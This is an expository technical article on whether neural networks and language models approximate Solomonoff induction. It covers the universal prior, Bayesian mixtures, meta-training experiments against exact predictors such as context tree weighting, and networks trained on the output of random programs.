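# Neural networks and language models as approximate Solomonoff inductors

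## Solomonoff induction and what it means to approximate it

Solomonoff induction is a method for predicting the next symbols in a sequence. It considers every computer program that could have produced the symbols seen so far, halves a program's weight for each additional bit of its length, and takes the weighted average of their predictions. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), which had few rigorous results. Leonid Levin made the theory mathematically rigorous around 1970, and Solomonoff published the main theorem about its accuracy in 1978.

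No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and for most of its history it served as an ideal with which to compare practical methods. Neural networks have brought it back into discussion, and *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) lists half a dozen recent papers that use it to help explain why deep learning works. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya et al., 2026), a review by Google DeepMind researchers largely of their own group's work, makes one of the bolder statements. It suggests that large sequence models may be among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far, while granting that the gap is still large and will never close completely. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what "approximation" means, which requires some definitions.

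### Scoring a prediction

A predictor reads a sequence one symbol at a time and, before each symbol, gives a probability to every symbol that might come next. Its usual score is the log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that then occurred. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2, 3 bits if it was 1/8, and infinite if it was zero. The probability ρ(x) that a predictor ρ gives to a whole sequence x is the product of the probabilities at each step, so the losses add up to −log₂ ρ(x).

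This total is also nearly the size of x as a compressed file, because arithmetic coding, a standard technique, turns any predictor ρ into a compressor that stores x in −log₂ ρ(x) bits plus a small overhead. This is why writers on this subject often use "predicts well" and "compresses well" interchangeably.

Now let the symbols come from a random source with distribution μ. The expected log loss of ρ then splits into two parts, a decomposition on which Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, build their analysis:

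expected log loss of ρ = H(μ) + D(μ‖ρ)

H(μ) is the entropy of the source, the loss that remains even when the predictor is identical to μ. D(μ‖ρ) is the KL divergence, the expected value of log₂(μ(x)/ρ(x)), which is the extra loss from predicting with ρ when the data come from μ. Because the logarithm is concave, the expected logarithm of ρ(x)/μ(x), which equals −D(μ‖ρ), cannot exceed the logarithm of the expected ratio. The expected ratio is at most 1 because the probabilities in ρ sum to 1, so its logarithm is at most 0. Hence D(μ‖ρ) is never negative, and it is zero only when ρ and μ agree. Expected log loss is therefore lowest when the predictor equals the true distribution.

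For example, a bent coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of 0.811 bits per toss. A predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.5 loses 1 bit per toss, which is 0.189 more than necessary. One that gives heads 0.9 correctly favors heads but is overconfident, and it loses 0.944 bits per toss on average, or 0.133 more than necessary.

A predictor's regret on a sequence is its log loss minus that of a stated reference predictor. When the reference is the true source, expected regret is the KL divergence between the source and the predictor. The KL divergence between two distributions over sequences of n symbols is the sum, over the n steps, of the expected divergence between their next-symbol predictions.

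### Averaging over hypotheses

Usually the true source is unknown. A Bayesian mixture deals with this by starting from a list of hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, and so on, each of them a complete rule for assigning probabilities to sequences. Each hypothesis has a positive prior weight wᵢ, and the weights sum to at most 1. The mixture gives a sequence the probability

ξ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ μᵢ(x)

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol by averaging the predictions of all its hypotheses, using their current weights. After the symbol arrives, it computes the posterior weights by multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the symbol, then rescaling the results to sum to 1.

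The main guarantee for mixtures takes one line to derive. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so ξ(x) ≥ w μ(x) for any hypothesis μ with prior weight w. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + log₂(1/w)

The mixture's regret relative to μ is at most log₂(1/w) bits. As Sterkenburg emphasises, this holds on every sequence, however long, whether or not μ produced it. If μ did produce the data, averaging over sequences shows that the KL divergence between μ and the mixture, summed over all time, is also at most log₂(1/w) bits. The average over the first n symbols is therefore at most log₂(1/w)/n bits per symbol, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

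Suppose a string of bits comes either from a fair coin, with prior weight 2⁻², or from strict alternation (0101...), with prior weight 2⁻⁵. The prior odds are 8 to 1 for the coin. The first ten bits are then 0101010101. The coin hypothesis gives this string a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, so its prior weight times this probability is 2⁻¹². Alternation gives the string a probability of 1, so its product is 2⁻⁵. The posterior odds are therefore 2⁷, or 128 to 1, for alternation. Alternation gives a probability of 1 that the next bit is 0, and the coin gives 1/2, so the mixture gives (128 + 0.5)/129, or about 0.996.

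The same numbers illustrate the regret bound. Over the ten bits, the mixture of the two hypotheses has a log loss of 4.99 bits and alternation alone has none, so the mixture's regret is just under the bound of log₂(2⁵) = 5. If the eleventh bit breaks the pattern, it rules out alternation and adds about 8 bits to the mixture's loss. The mixture's total is then 13 bits, and the fair coin's is 11. Even after this confident mistake, the regret relative to the fair coin is exactly 2 bits, which is the bound for a hypothesis of weight 2⁻².

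### Every program as a hypothesis

Solomonoff proposed treating every program as a hypothesis and weighting each by its length. This requires a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the chosen machine output x. It is named after Andrei Kolmogorov, who arrived at the idea independently. Solomonoff had already introduced it as an auxiliary concept while developing his prior, according to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*.

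Now feed the machine random bits, one coin flip after another, as if they were a program. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. A particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2 to the power −ℓ, so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over programs p whose output begins with x

The sum includes a program only if it needs its last bit to produce x, which avoids double counting. *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2003) states this condition. The shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)), so M(x) is at least that large. Every other program that fits the data also contributes, but one twenty bits longer contributes about a millionth as much. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x).

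Some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything more, so the probabilities that M gives to a 0 and to a 1 as the next bit sum to slightly less than 1. Solomonoff rescaled them to sum to 1. A neural network's output probabilities always sum to 1, so *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) takes this rescaled version of M as the natural target for training.

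M is itself a Bayesian mixture, over all sources that a program can describe, computable ones included. (The class has to be slightly wider than the computable sources for the mathematics to close.) For a random source μ, write K(μ) for the length of the shortest program that turns coin flips into sequences distributed as μ. Such a source has a prior weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), and the mixture bound then limits the total KL divergence to about K(μ) bits. Squared differences between probabilities never exceed ln 2 times the KL divergence in bits. Put together, these two facts give Solomonoff's bound:

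Σₜ E Σₐ (M(a | past) − μ(a | past))² ≤ K(μ) ln 2

The outer sum runs over all time steps, E averages over the pasts that μ generates, and the inner sum runs over the possible next symbols a. The left side has infinitely many terms and the right side is a fixed number, so the expected squared error must approach zero. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total expected squared error over an infinite sequence is at most 693.

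The constant varies between texts. Solomonoff gives half of K ln 2, because he counts only the error in the probability of a 1 and leaves out the matching error for 0. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* also has the factor of one half, plus an additive constant. For a deterministic source, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states that the total probability M puts on wrong symbols, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most K ln 2.

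The bound becomes less useful as K grows. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) notes that a guarantee of fewer than a million errors is of little use, and gives another bound, on future errors, that depends on the complexity of the source given the data already seen. This conditional complexity can be very small even when K is very large. Ordinary prose presumably comes from a source whose shortest program is very long, so the bound on future errors seems more relevant for language.

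M cannot be computed exactly, because no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually print more output. Any computable predictor also fails on some computable sequence, such as the one in which each next bit is a bit to which the predictor gives probability 1/2 or less. Changing the universal machine changes M(x) by at most a factor of 2^c, where c is roughly the length of the program that makes one machine emulate the other, but c can be arbitrarily large if any universal machine is allowed.

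People disagree about how much this dependence on the machine matters. For two machines fixed in advance, c is a constant, and its effect per symbol vanishes as the sequence grows. Sterkenburg points out that this helps little with a particular finite sequence, since someone who picks the machine after seeing the data can make the ratio between the two probabilities anything they like. Solomonoff considered the freedom to choose a machine useful, because researchers can build in prior knowledge by giving short codes to concepts likely to matter, which lowers the error bound. The universal prior is therefore a family of priors, and the bound has a definite size only once a machine is chosen.

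### Networks that predict text

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numerical parameters. These parameters are also called weights, but they are unrelated to the prior weights of a mixture. Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines the numbers at one position with those at earlier positions, giving more influence to the positions most relevant to the current one. The network then outputs a probability for every possible next token. A transformer is therefore a sequential predictor in the sense used above, with a limit on how much text it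 can take in at once.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. An algorithm compares the network's predictions with the tokens that actually follow in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the log loss. After all training ends, the parameters stay fixed, but the predictions still improve as the model processes more of its input. For example, if a prompt lists a few English words, each with its French translation, the correct French word becomes far more probable after the next English word. This improvement is called in-context learning, and the input it draws on is called the context.

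### The training claim and the context claim

So there are two places where induction might be happening, and writers on the subject often run them together.

According to the training claim, adjusting the parameters is itself a form of universal induction over the training data. The observed sequence is the whole body of training text. Each setting of the parameters defines a predictor, and training has to favour settings that amount to short descriptions of the text, much as the universal prior favours short programs. Evidence that networks, or the methods used to train them, prefer simplicity would support the claim. Sterkenburg discusses one such finding, by Mingard and colleagues in 2025. They drew the parameters of a small network at random and recorded which function of true-or-false inputs it computed. The probability of a function fell exponentially with its complexity, as estimated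 by a common compression algorithm. This is a real bias towards simple functions, as measured by that one algorithm. But the experiment is far removed from pretraining a language model, because it used a small network of a different type from a transformer and measured the bias before any training on data. Sterkenburg also doubts that calling the bias a stand-in for the universal prior adds anything to the finding.

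The context claim is about the finished model. The observed sequence is only the text in the context, perhaps a few thousand tokens. The hypotheses are the processes that might have produced this text, and the prior over them comes from the training data. Li and Teng describe two nested processes, an outer one that changes the parameters across many training tasks and an inner one that adapts to the current task through the model's memory of its context. The claim rests on a theorem that training on sequences from many sources, carried to the lowest possible loss, yields the Bayesian mixture over those sources. This mixture would be the universal prior if the sources were random programs in the right proportions. With people writing on the internet as the sources, it would be a mixture over whatever produces such writing, and how close that is to the universal prior is a separate question.

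Either claim could hold without the other. Genewein and colleagues note that the theory behind in-context prediction describes only the final trained network and does not predict how training will proceed. A network might therefore learn to weigh hypotheses about its context almost perfectly through a training process that looks nothing like Bayesian updating. Conversely, a training run might compress its text very well by storing a huge number of facts and common phrasings, but produce a model that handles unfamiliar patterns in a prompt badly.

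Solomonoff induction would treat the training text and the context as one long sequence and apply a single rule to both. A network instead handles the training text through slow parameter changes and the context through fast computation, so evidence about one of these mechanisms does not automatically apply to the other.

### What would count as an approximation

One way to test a network is to score how well it predicts the output of programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues show how to make the universal prior computable by allowing only programs of at most L bits, stopping each run after s steps, and cutting the output at n symbols. As the three limits grow, the resulting distribution approaches M. An experimenter can then run random programs, have the network predict their output, and measure its regret relative to a stated reference. This tests prediction over a very wide range of patterns,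 but the result is an average. Most random programs print something trivial, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge in their review, so a network could score well overall and still fail on nearly all the programs that do anything elaborate.

A stricter test compares each of the network's predictions with the exact posterior, but it works only where the Bayesian mixture can be calculated, for instance over coins of unknown bias. Genewein and colleagues define the amortization gap as the KL divergence from the exact mixture's next-symbol distribution to the network's, given the same context. On sequences drawn from the mixture itself, this test agrees with the regret test on average, because the expected excess log loss over the mixture equals the KL divergence summed over the steps. The two tests need not agree on other sequences. A network can match the exact posterior on every kind of sequence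 it met in training and differ from it arbitrarily on longer sequences or ones from a different source, and no theorem about mixtures rules this out. A match over a narrow class of sources also doesn't show that the network would match a mixture over a universal class.

Solomonoff induction is universal because its total error on every computable source has a finite limit, which depends on the source. This guarantee is the most demanding standard for an approximation, and no trained network can fully meet it. A network with fixed parameters is a computable predictor, and every computable predictor keeps failing forever on some computable sequence. Weaker guarantees are possible. One can restrict the sources to programs below some length and running time, or ask, as Li and Teng do, how much the error on a single source may grow when the predictor is only close to the ideal mixture. Good average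 performance across sources doesn't answer that question, because a source with a tiny prior weight hardly affects the average.

Sterkenburg objects that any computable predictor, even a bad one, approximates Solomonoff induction relative to some universal machine and some finite limit on program length and running time. The machine can be defined so that, within that limit, it emulates only that predictor. Saying that language models approximate Solomonoff induction, without specifying a machine, therefore does not distinguish them from any other computable predictor. Sterkenburg adds that any computable approximation loses the one property that distinguished Solomonoff induction, its reliability on every computable source, and that the advice to approximate it amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible.

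The objection holds against descriptions fitted to a model after the fact. It is weaker against an experiment where researchers fix the machine, the limits and the reference predictor before training, because the network can then fail the test. Even so, the choice of machine is an assumption about which patterns are likely, and a good score on one machine's programs is evidence about that machine's prior.

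## Networks trained on sources whose best predictor is known

The context claim rests on a theorem about meta-training. Each training step draws a source μᵢ from a list with probability wᵢ, draws a sequence x from that source, and slightly adjusts the network's parameters to lower its log loss on x. The network starts each sequence with its memory reset and receives only the symbols, with no label for the source. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) shows that the Bayesian mixture over the sources, with prior weights wᵢ, achieves the lowest expected log loss.

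### Why the optimum is a Bayesian mixture

Write ρ(x) for the probability the network gives to a whole sequence. Its expected loss averages over both random draws:

Σᵢ wᵢ Σₓ μᵢ(x) (−log₂ ρ(x)) = −Σₓ ξ(x) log₂ ρ(x) = H(ξ) + D(ξ‖ρ)

The first equality swaps the two sums. The loss depends on the sequence and not on which source produced it, so the weighted source probabilities add up to the mixture ξ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ μᵢ(x). The second equality is the usual split of expected log loss into entropy and KL divergence, with ξ as the true distribution. Training cannot change H(ξ), and the KL divergence is zero only when ρ equals ξ, so the mixture is the unique optimum.

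A network at the optimum outputs the posterior-weighted average of the sources' predictions, even though nobody computes a posterior during training. This follows from how the training sequences are sampled. Among sequences that begin with a given past, each source appears in proportion to its posterior weight given that past. The next symbols in those sequences therefore occur with exactly the frequencies that the posterior average predicts, and the log loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match those frequencies. Researchers call this amortized inference, because the work of inference is done once, during training, and the network then produces posterior predictions with its parameters frozen.

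The theorem establishes what the optimum is, but not that a real network reaches it. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) name two conditions for reaching it. Realizability requires that some setting of the parameters makes the network compute the mixture, and convergence requires that training finds that setting. They also prove that realizability fails, in general, for any predictor without memory, because such a predictor must give the same probability of heads on the eleventh throw whether the first ten landed all heads or all tails. The argument extends to predictors that use only the last k symbols, for any fixed k, although a larger k should allow a better approximation.

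The theorem also concerns expected loss, which assumes an unlimited supply of new sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that the predictor with the lowest loss on a fixed set of sequences is one that reproduces the frequencies in that set, including those that arose by chance. Drawing new sequences throughout training avoids this problem.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose every source is a coin, and training draws its probability of heads, θ, uniformly between 0 and 1. The mixture gives a particular sequence with h heads and k tails the probability

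∫₀¹ θʰ (1−θ)ᵏ dθ = h! k! / (h + k + 1)!

Dividing the value for h + 1 heads by the value for h heads gives the probability that the next throw lands heads, which is (h + 1)/(h + k + 2), known as Laplace's rule. After 7 heads in 10 throws, the rule gives 8/12, or about 0.667, and a perfectly trained network must output that number rather than the observed frequency of 0.7. The difference is larger early on. After a single throw that landed heads, Laplace's rule gives 2/3, while a predictor that used the observed frequency would give 1 and would have infinite loss if the next throw landed tails.

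The optimal rule depends on how training draws the coins. Many of the experiments below draw θ from a distribution called Beta(½, ½), which favors strongly biased coins. The optimal prediction is then (h + ½)/(h + k + 1), or 0.682 after the same 7 heads and 3 tails. If every coin instead has θ equal to 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, the posterior odds after those throws are 256 to 1 in favor of 0.8, and the optimal prediction is 0.798. All three predictions are correct for their own training distributions, so whoever chooses the training sources also determines the network's prior.

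In the uniform case, the optimal predictor needs to store only two numbers, the counts of heads and tails. Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM on sequences of ten throws. An LSTM is a recurrent network, whose memory is a fixed-size list of numbers that it updates after each symbol. When they plotted the network's memory states in two dimensions, the states formed a grid that closely resembled the grid of possible counts.

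### Tests against exact predictors

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theorem more widely in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks with known optimal solutions, using coins, three-sided dice, and numbers from exponential and normal distributions. Four further tasks required choosing repeatedly between two gambling machines with unknown payouts. They trained ten networks separately on each task, using sequences of 20 steps. On the prediction tasks, they summed the KL divergence from the exact predictor to the network over all steps. After training, the networks' predictions were virtually indistinguishable from the exact predictor's. The ten networks behaved differently early in training and then converged on the same solution, as the theorem predicts when both conditions hold.

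A few running totals are enough for optimal prediction in those tasks, but not for the sources Genewein and colleagues chose. Their 256-bit sequences came from a coin whose bias changed to a new random value at unmarked moments, somewhat as the topic of a document can change without notice. The optimal predictor has to jointly weigh the possible positions of the switches and the possible biases between them.

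Exact predictors exist for some of these sources. Partition tree weighting covers sources that switch at the midpoint with probability 1/2, then at the midpoint of each half, again with probability 1/2, and so on. The number of possible arrangements of switches grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, but a recursive algorithm averages over all of them efficiently. LIN, a method Frans Willems published in 1996, averages over every possible placement of switches, with different prior weights, in time proportional to the square of the length.

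The team trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, transformers, and recurrent networks with an added stack for storage. They trained each architecture from ten random starting points and tested it on 10,000 new sequences. On the LIN sources, every run of every architecture matched the exact predictor almost perfectly. On the partition-tree sources, the best run of each architecture was close to optimal, with a slightly larger error for the simple recurrent network, but the median runs differed between architectures. Convergence therefore can't be assumed, even on sources this small. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* says that such networks can perfectly match exact inference, which is a little stronger than these results support.

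When tested on segments of random length, networks trained on LIN sources performed about as well as the exact LIN predictor, which is also not optimal for such segments. On the same test, networks trained on partition-tree sources did slightly better than the exact predictor for those sources, but the networks that had matched that predictor most closely in training seemed to lose this advantage. The networks had evidently learned the particular assumptions built into their training sources, along with the errors that follow from them. They generalized less well to longer sequences. On sequences of up to 4,096 bits, every architecture did worse than the exact predictor, though the LSTMs came closest to it.

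### Context tree weighting

In a Markov source, the probability of the next symbol depends on the last few symbols, called the context. In a variable-order Markov source, the length of the context varies. For instance, the next symbol may depend only on the last symbol if that was a 0, but on the last two if it was a 1. A binary tree describes such a source, with one leaf for each context, and each leaf has its own probability that the next symbol is 1.

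Grau-Moya and colleagues generated these trees at random. They began with a single empty context, meaning one coin for the whole sequence. They left it alone with probability 1/2 and otherwise split it in two according to the preceding symbol. They did the same for each new context, up to a maximum depth of 24, and drew a bias for each leaf from Beta(½, ½). Half of the resulting sources are single coins and another eighth use only the last symbol, but a few trees are so large that the average number of leaves is 13.

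The mixture over all these trees has far too many terms to add up one by one. Context tree weighting, which Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, calculates it exactly in four steps:

1. For every context s up to the maximum depth, count the zeros (a) and ones (b) that have followed it.
2. Calculate KT(a, b), the probability that a single coin with a bias from Beta(½, ½) would produce those symbols in that order.
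3. Set P(s) = KT(a, b) for the longest contexts. Then work back towards the empty context with P(s) = ½ KT(a, b) + ½ P(0s) P(1s), where 0s and 1s are the context s extended by one earlier symbol. The first term covers the trees that stop at s, and the second covers those that split it.
4. The value of P for the empty context is the mixture's probability for the whole sequence. To predict a symbol, divide the value with that symbol added by the value without it.

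Suppose the maximum depth is 1, the sequence is 01010101, and the symbol before it is treated as a 0. The sequence has four zeros and four ones, so a single coin gives it a probability of KT(4, 4), or 0.00107. The split source counts separately after each symbol. One zero and four ones follow a 0, and three zeros follow a 1. The KT values for these counts are 0.0273 and 0.3125, and their product is 0.00854, which is 8 times the single coin's probability. Because the last symbol was a 1, the split source predicts a 0 next with probability 3.5/4, or 0.875, while the single coin predicts it with probability 0.5. The mixture weights these predictions 8 to 1, which gives (8 × 0.875 + 0.5)/9, or 0.833.

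Each new symbol changes the counts along only one path through the tree, so the method is fast. Like the method, a network trained on these sources has to balance long contexts, which may be more informative, against short ones, which have more data.

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several architectures in three sizes, each for 500,000 steps with 128 sequences of 256 bits per step, and tested them on 6,000 new sequences. Regret fell with size in every architecture. The largest transformer, with six layers, matched context tree weighting, and the largest LSTM came close enough that the researchers also count it as a match. Performance was similar across tree depths but weaker for contexts of medium length, and contexts of 11 symbols or more were too rare to measure reliably. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the transformers' predictions deteriorated rapidly after bit 256, while the LSTMs held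 up best.

### Structure shared between contexts

Context tree weighting estimates the coin's bias at each leaf separately, so what happens in one context doesn't affect its estimate of the bias in another. In language, one context presumably does carry information about others. In *Learning Source Structure* (October 2026), Feder and Urbanke built sources with up to 64 symbols in which contexts inform one another, and compared transformers with the exact mixture, which they calculated numerically.

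In one family of sources, each symbol stands for a pair of values, and each half of the pair follows its own Markov chain over eight values. A predictor that uses this structure needs to estimate two 8-by-8 tables of probabilities instead of one 64-by-64 table. The largest gap between two-layer transformers and the exact mixture was 0.124 bits per symbol. With four layers, the largest gap fell to between 0.04 and 0.05 bits.

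A harder version, with 16 symbols, reassigned the pairs to symbols at random for every sequence, so a predictor had to infer the pairing from the context. After 1,024 symbols, the exact mixture had a regret of 0.038 bits per symbol, and a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairing had a regret of 0.124. The two-layer transformers did no better than the latter, at 0.143 and 0.134. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040, but because both size and training changed, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

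Feder and Urbanke then tested trained transformers under conditions that differed from training. In one test they scrambled the labels of the paired source. The exact mixture contains only hypotheses with the original pairing, so it can never adapt to the scrambled one, and its theoretical eventual regret is 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, its measured regret was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309. A plain table of symbol-to-symbol frequencies would eventually learn the scrambled source, so the transformer reproduced a specific failure of the mixture. Scrambled sequences are so improbable under the training distribution that they contribute almost nothing to the training loss. This agreement is therefore stronger evidence that the transformer approximates the mixture than a low loss on familiar sequences would be.

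In another test, both chains changed partway through the sequence. The exact mixture implies an extra loss of 0.345 bits, twice that of a single change, and the transformer's extra loss was 0.350 bits. This is weaker evidence, because any predictor that handles the two chains separately and in the same way would also have twice the extra loss.

A third test used a family of sources in which every context shares an underlying preference for certain symbols. It measured the benefit of copying, which means predicting the symbol that followed the current one last time. For one setting of the source, the benefit after 64 symbols was 0.262 bits for the exact mixture and 0.263 bits for the transformer, each with a standard error of about 0.03. When the order of the symbols carried no information, the benefit was slightly negative for both.

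### What matching predictions reveal about the algorithm

Two predictors can agree on every input and compute their answers differently. As Feder and Urbanke write, "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation." Laplace's rule divides one count by another without weighing possible biases, and context tree weighting never lists the trees. Both give the mixture's exact predictions without carrying out the averaging that defines it. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that the transformer implements a mixture over trees because its predictions overlap with those of context tree weighting. This holds as a description of its outputs on the sequences they tested, but the overlap is weak evidence about how it computes them.

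Mikulik and colleagues trained a small network to translate an LSTM's memory state into the state of the exact predictor, such as its counts of heads and tails, and another to translate in the opposite direction. Given the translated LSTM state, the exact predictor made nearly the same prediction as the LSTM. When the LSTM was given a state translated from the exact predictor, its outputs were sometimes noticeably off. The likely reason is that an LSTM may store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as different states even though the counts are the same, since the training loss does not penalize such redundancy.

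The states of untrained LSTMs often translated about as accurately as those of trained ones. A large random recurrent network tends to give every history its own memory state, from which a translator can recover the counts. Finding the right statistics inside a network is therefore poor evidence that the network uses them, unless its outputs also match those of the best predictor.

Feder and Urbanke suggest, but do not test, that attention in a transformer finds the earlier occurrences of the current symbol and counts what followed them, while other parts of each layer convert the counts into probabilities. The recursion in context tree weighting works the same way at bit 1,000 as at bit 200, so a transformer that breaks down after bit 256 may not have learned it in a general form. It may instead have learned something close to the recursion, which then failed because the signals marking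 positions beyond 256 never occurred in training. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Why Markov sources are far from universal

Context tree weighting is universal only for sources with a limited memory. Consider the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 and so on, in which each run of ones is one longer than the last. Ortega and colleagues use it as an example of a pattern that people continue easily. A short program prints it, so the total error of Solomonoff induction on it is finite. But once the runs exceed 24 ones, the last 24 symbols look the same in the middle of a run as at its end. A predictor limited to contexts of 24 symbols therefore cannot predict when the next zero is due, and it makes errors indefinitely. A greater maximum depth only postpones the problem. By the meta-training theorem, a network trained perfectly on these trees would make the same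 errors, because the mixture over trees is its optimum.

The sources in these experiments are also unusual in having exact predictors that run quickly. Genewein and colleagues note that real-world data lack such a reference, and they call it speculative to extend their findings to more complex sources. Fast exact algorithms also make realizability more plausible, since a network has some efficient computation to imitate. No comparably fast algorithm is known for a mixture over programs, and whether a network of practical size could represent even a rough version of that mixture is a much harder question than any these experiments addressed.

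## Networks trained on the output of random programs

In the same 2024 paper as their Markov experiments, Grau-Moya and colleagues also tried to obtain a mixture over programs more directly, by running millions of random programs and training networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. By the meta-training theorem, a perfectly trained network would perform Solomonoff induction on its context, within fixed limits on running time and length.

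### A language for random programs

In most programming languages, a random string of characters is almost never a valid program. The team designed BrainPhoque, a variant of a minimal language from 1993 called Brainfuck, so that every string of instructions runs. A BrainPhoque program works on a ring of 200 memory cells, each holding a whole number from 0 to 16. All cells start at 0, and a pointer marks the current one. The language has seven instructions:

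- `>` and `<` move the pointer one cell to the right or left.
- `+` and `-` raise or lower the number in the current cell by 1, wrapping around between 16 and 0.
- `.` adds the number in the current cell to the output.
- `[` and `]` enclose a loop. At `[`, execution skips the loop if the current cell holds 0 and enters it otherwise. At `]`, execution always returns to the matching `[`.

The sampling software writes each program while running it. Whenever execution reaches the end of the program so far, the software picks one of the seven instructions at random and carries it out. If it picks `[` while the current cell holds 0, it leaves the loop body blank and continues after the loop. It fills in the body only if execution later returns there with a nonzero value in the cell. It ignores any `]` without a matching `[`. A run ends after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols, whichever comes first.

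### One program from start to finish

The program `+[.-.+]` prints 1 and 0 alternately:

| Step | Instruction | Effect | Output so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `+` | The cell goes from 0 to 1 | none |
| 2 | `[` | The cell holds 1, so execution enters the loop | none |
| 3 | `.` | The program prints 1 | 1 |
| 4 | `-` | The cell goes from 1 to 0 | 1 |
| 5 | `.` | The program prints 0 | 1 0 |
| 6 | `+` | The cell goes from 0 to 1 | 1 0 |
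| 7 | `]` | Execution returns to `[` | 1 0 |

Steps 2 to 7 then repeat, printing two new symbols per pass. The run ends at step 767, when the program prints its 256th symbol. Execution never leaves the loop, so the software never picks an eighth instruction. By contrast, the program `+[.+]` prints the numbers from 1 to 16. The cell then wraps around to 0, the loop ends, and the software picks new instructions.

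The probability of picking the seven instructions of `+[.-.+]` in order is 1 in 7⁷, or 1 in 823,543. As in the Markov experiments, each network trained on 64 million sequences, so this program should have come up about 78 times. Moving the pointer before the first `+` doesn't change the output, so `>+[.-.+]` also prints 1010..., with one-seventh the probability. Together, the versions that begin with pointer moves add 40% to the probability of the sequence.

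### From samples to the universal prior

The limits on the runs make the universal prior computable. For any string x of at most n symbols, the limited version is

M(x; s, L, n) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over programs p of at most L bits whose output within s steps begins with x

Every run now ends, so a computer can in principle calculate the sum. Raising a limit can only add programs or lengthen their outputs, so the sum rises towards M(x). In BrainPhoque, the limit on steps also limits program length, because a program can execute at most 1,000 different instructions in 1,000 steps. Each instruction is one of seven, so specifying it takes log₂ 7, or about 2.81, bits.

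Some programs print fewer than 256 symbols in 1,000 steps, but most transformer software requires training sequences of equal length. The team padded the short sequences with arbitrary symbols and counted the log loss only up to the last real symbol, so the padding does not affect training.

Suppose 100 sampled outputs begin with x. Of these, 60 end there, 30 continue with a 0, and 10 continue with a 1. Only the 40 that continue contribute a loss for the next symbol, and the network minimizes this loss by giving 0 a probability of 0.75 and 1 a probability of 0.25. These are the rescaled probabilities, which sum to 1. If the team had marked the end of each output with a special symbol and counted the loss on it, the best probabilities would have been 0.3 for a 0, 0.1 for a 1, and 0.6 for the end. The network would then have learned the original prior, which assigns some probability to no further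 output.

Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that this procedure yields the universal prior in the limit. As the number of samples grows, the fraction of outputs that begin with x approaches M(x; s, L, n), by the law of large numbers, and raising the limits brings this value to M(x). The meta-training theorem then implies that a trained network approaches the rescaled prior, provided that the theorem's two conditions, realizability and convergence, hold. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic and acknowledge that the conclusion follows from them tautologically. Li and Teng analyze a separate problem, the effect of falling slightly short of the optimum.

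The need for unlimited samples is also a serious restriction. There are about 40 million strings of nine BrainPhoque instructions and 282 million strings of ten. Among 64 million training programs, a particular nine-instruction beginning appears once or twice on average, and a particular ten-instruction beginning usually doesn't appear. A network can therefore predict the output of most longer programs only by generalizing from other programs, and the convergence proof doesn't show how well it will do so.

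### Drawing programs from other distributions

Most random programs are a poor use of training time. Only about 1 in 5,000 produced an output that counted as interesting, meaning that it reached the full 256 symbols, was not too repetitive, and came from a program of at most 100 instructions after simplification. Drawing useful instruction sequences more often would help, but it changes the prior, which might then no longer be universal.

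Their main theorem shows that universality survives under mild conditions. Let Q be the distribution from which the programs come, with Q(q) the probability that a program begins with q. The new prior is

M_Q(x) = Σ Q(q), summed over programs q whose output begins with x

The theorem requires that Q is computable, that it gives every finite beginning a positive probability, and that this probability shrinks to zero as the beginning grows longer. Under these conditions, M_Q is exactly the ordinary universal prior of some other universal machine V. Sterkenburg published a similar result in 2017, as Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge.

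The proof builds V with the technique behind arithmetic coding. V reads fair coin flips, converts them into a program distributed according to Q, and runs this program on the original machine. For example, suppose that under Q each bit of a program is independently 0 with probability 0.9. The probability that a program begins with 100 zeros is then 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 2⁻¹⁵. Fair coin flips would produce these zeros with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but on V about 15 coin flips are enough to specify them.

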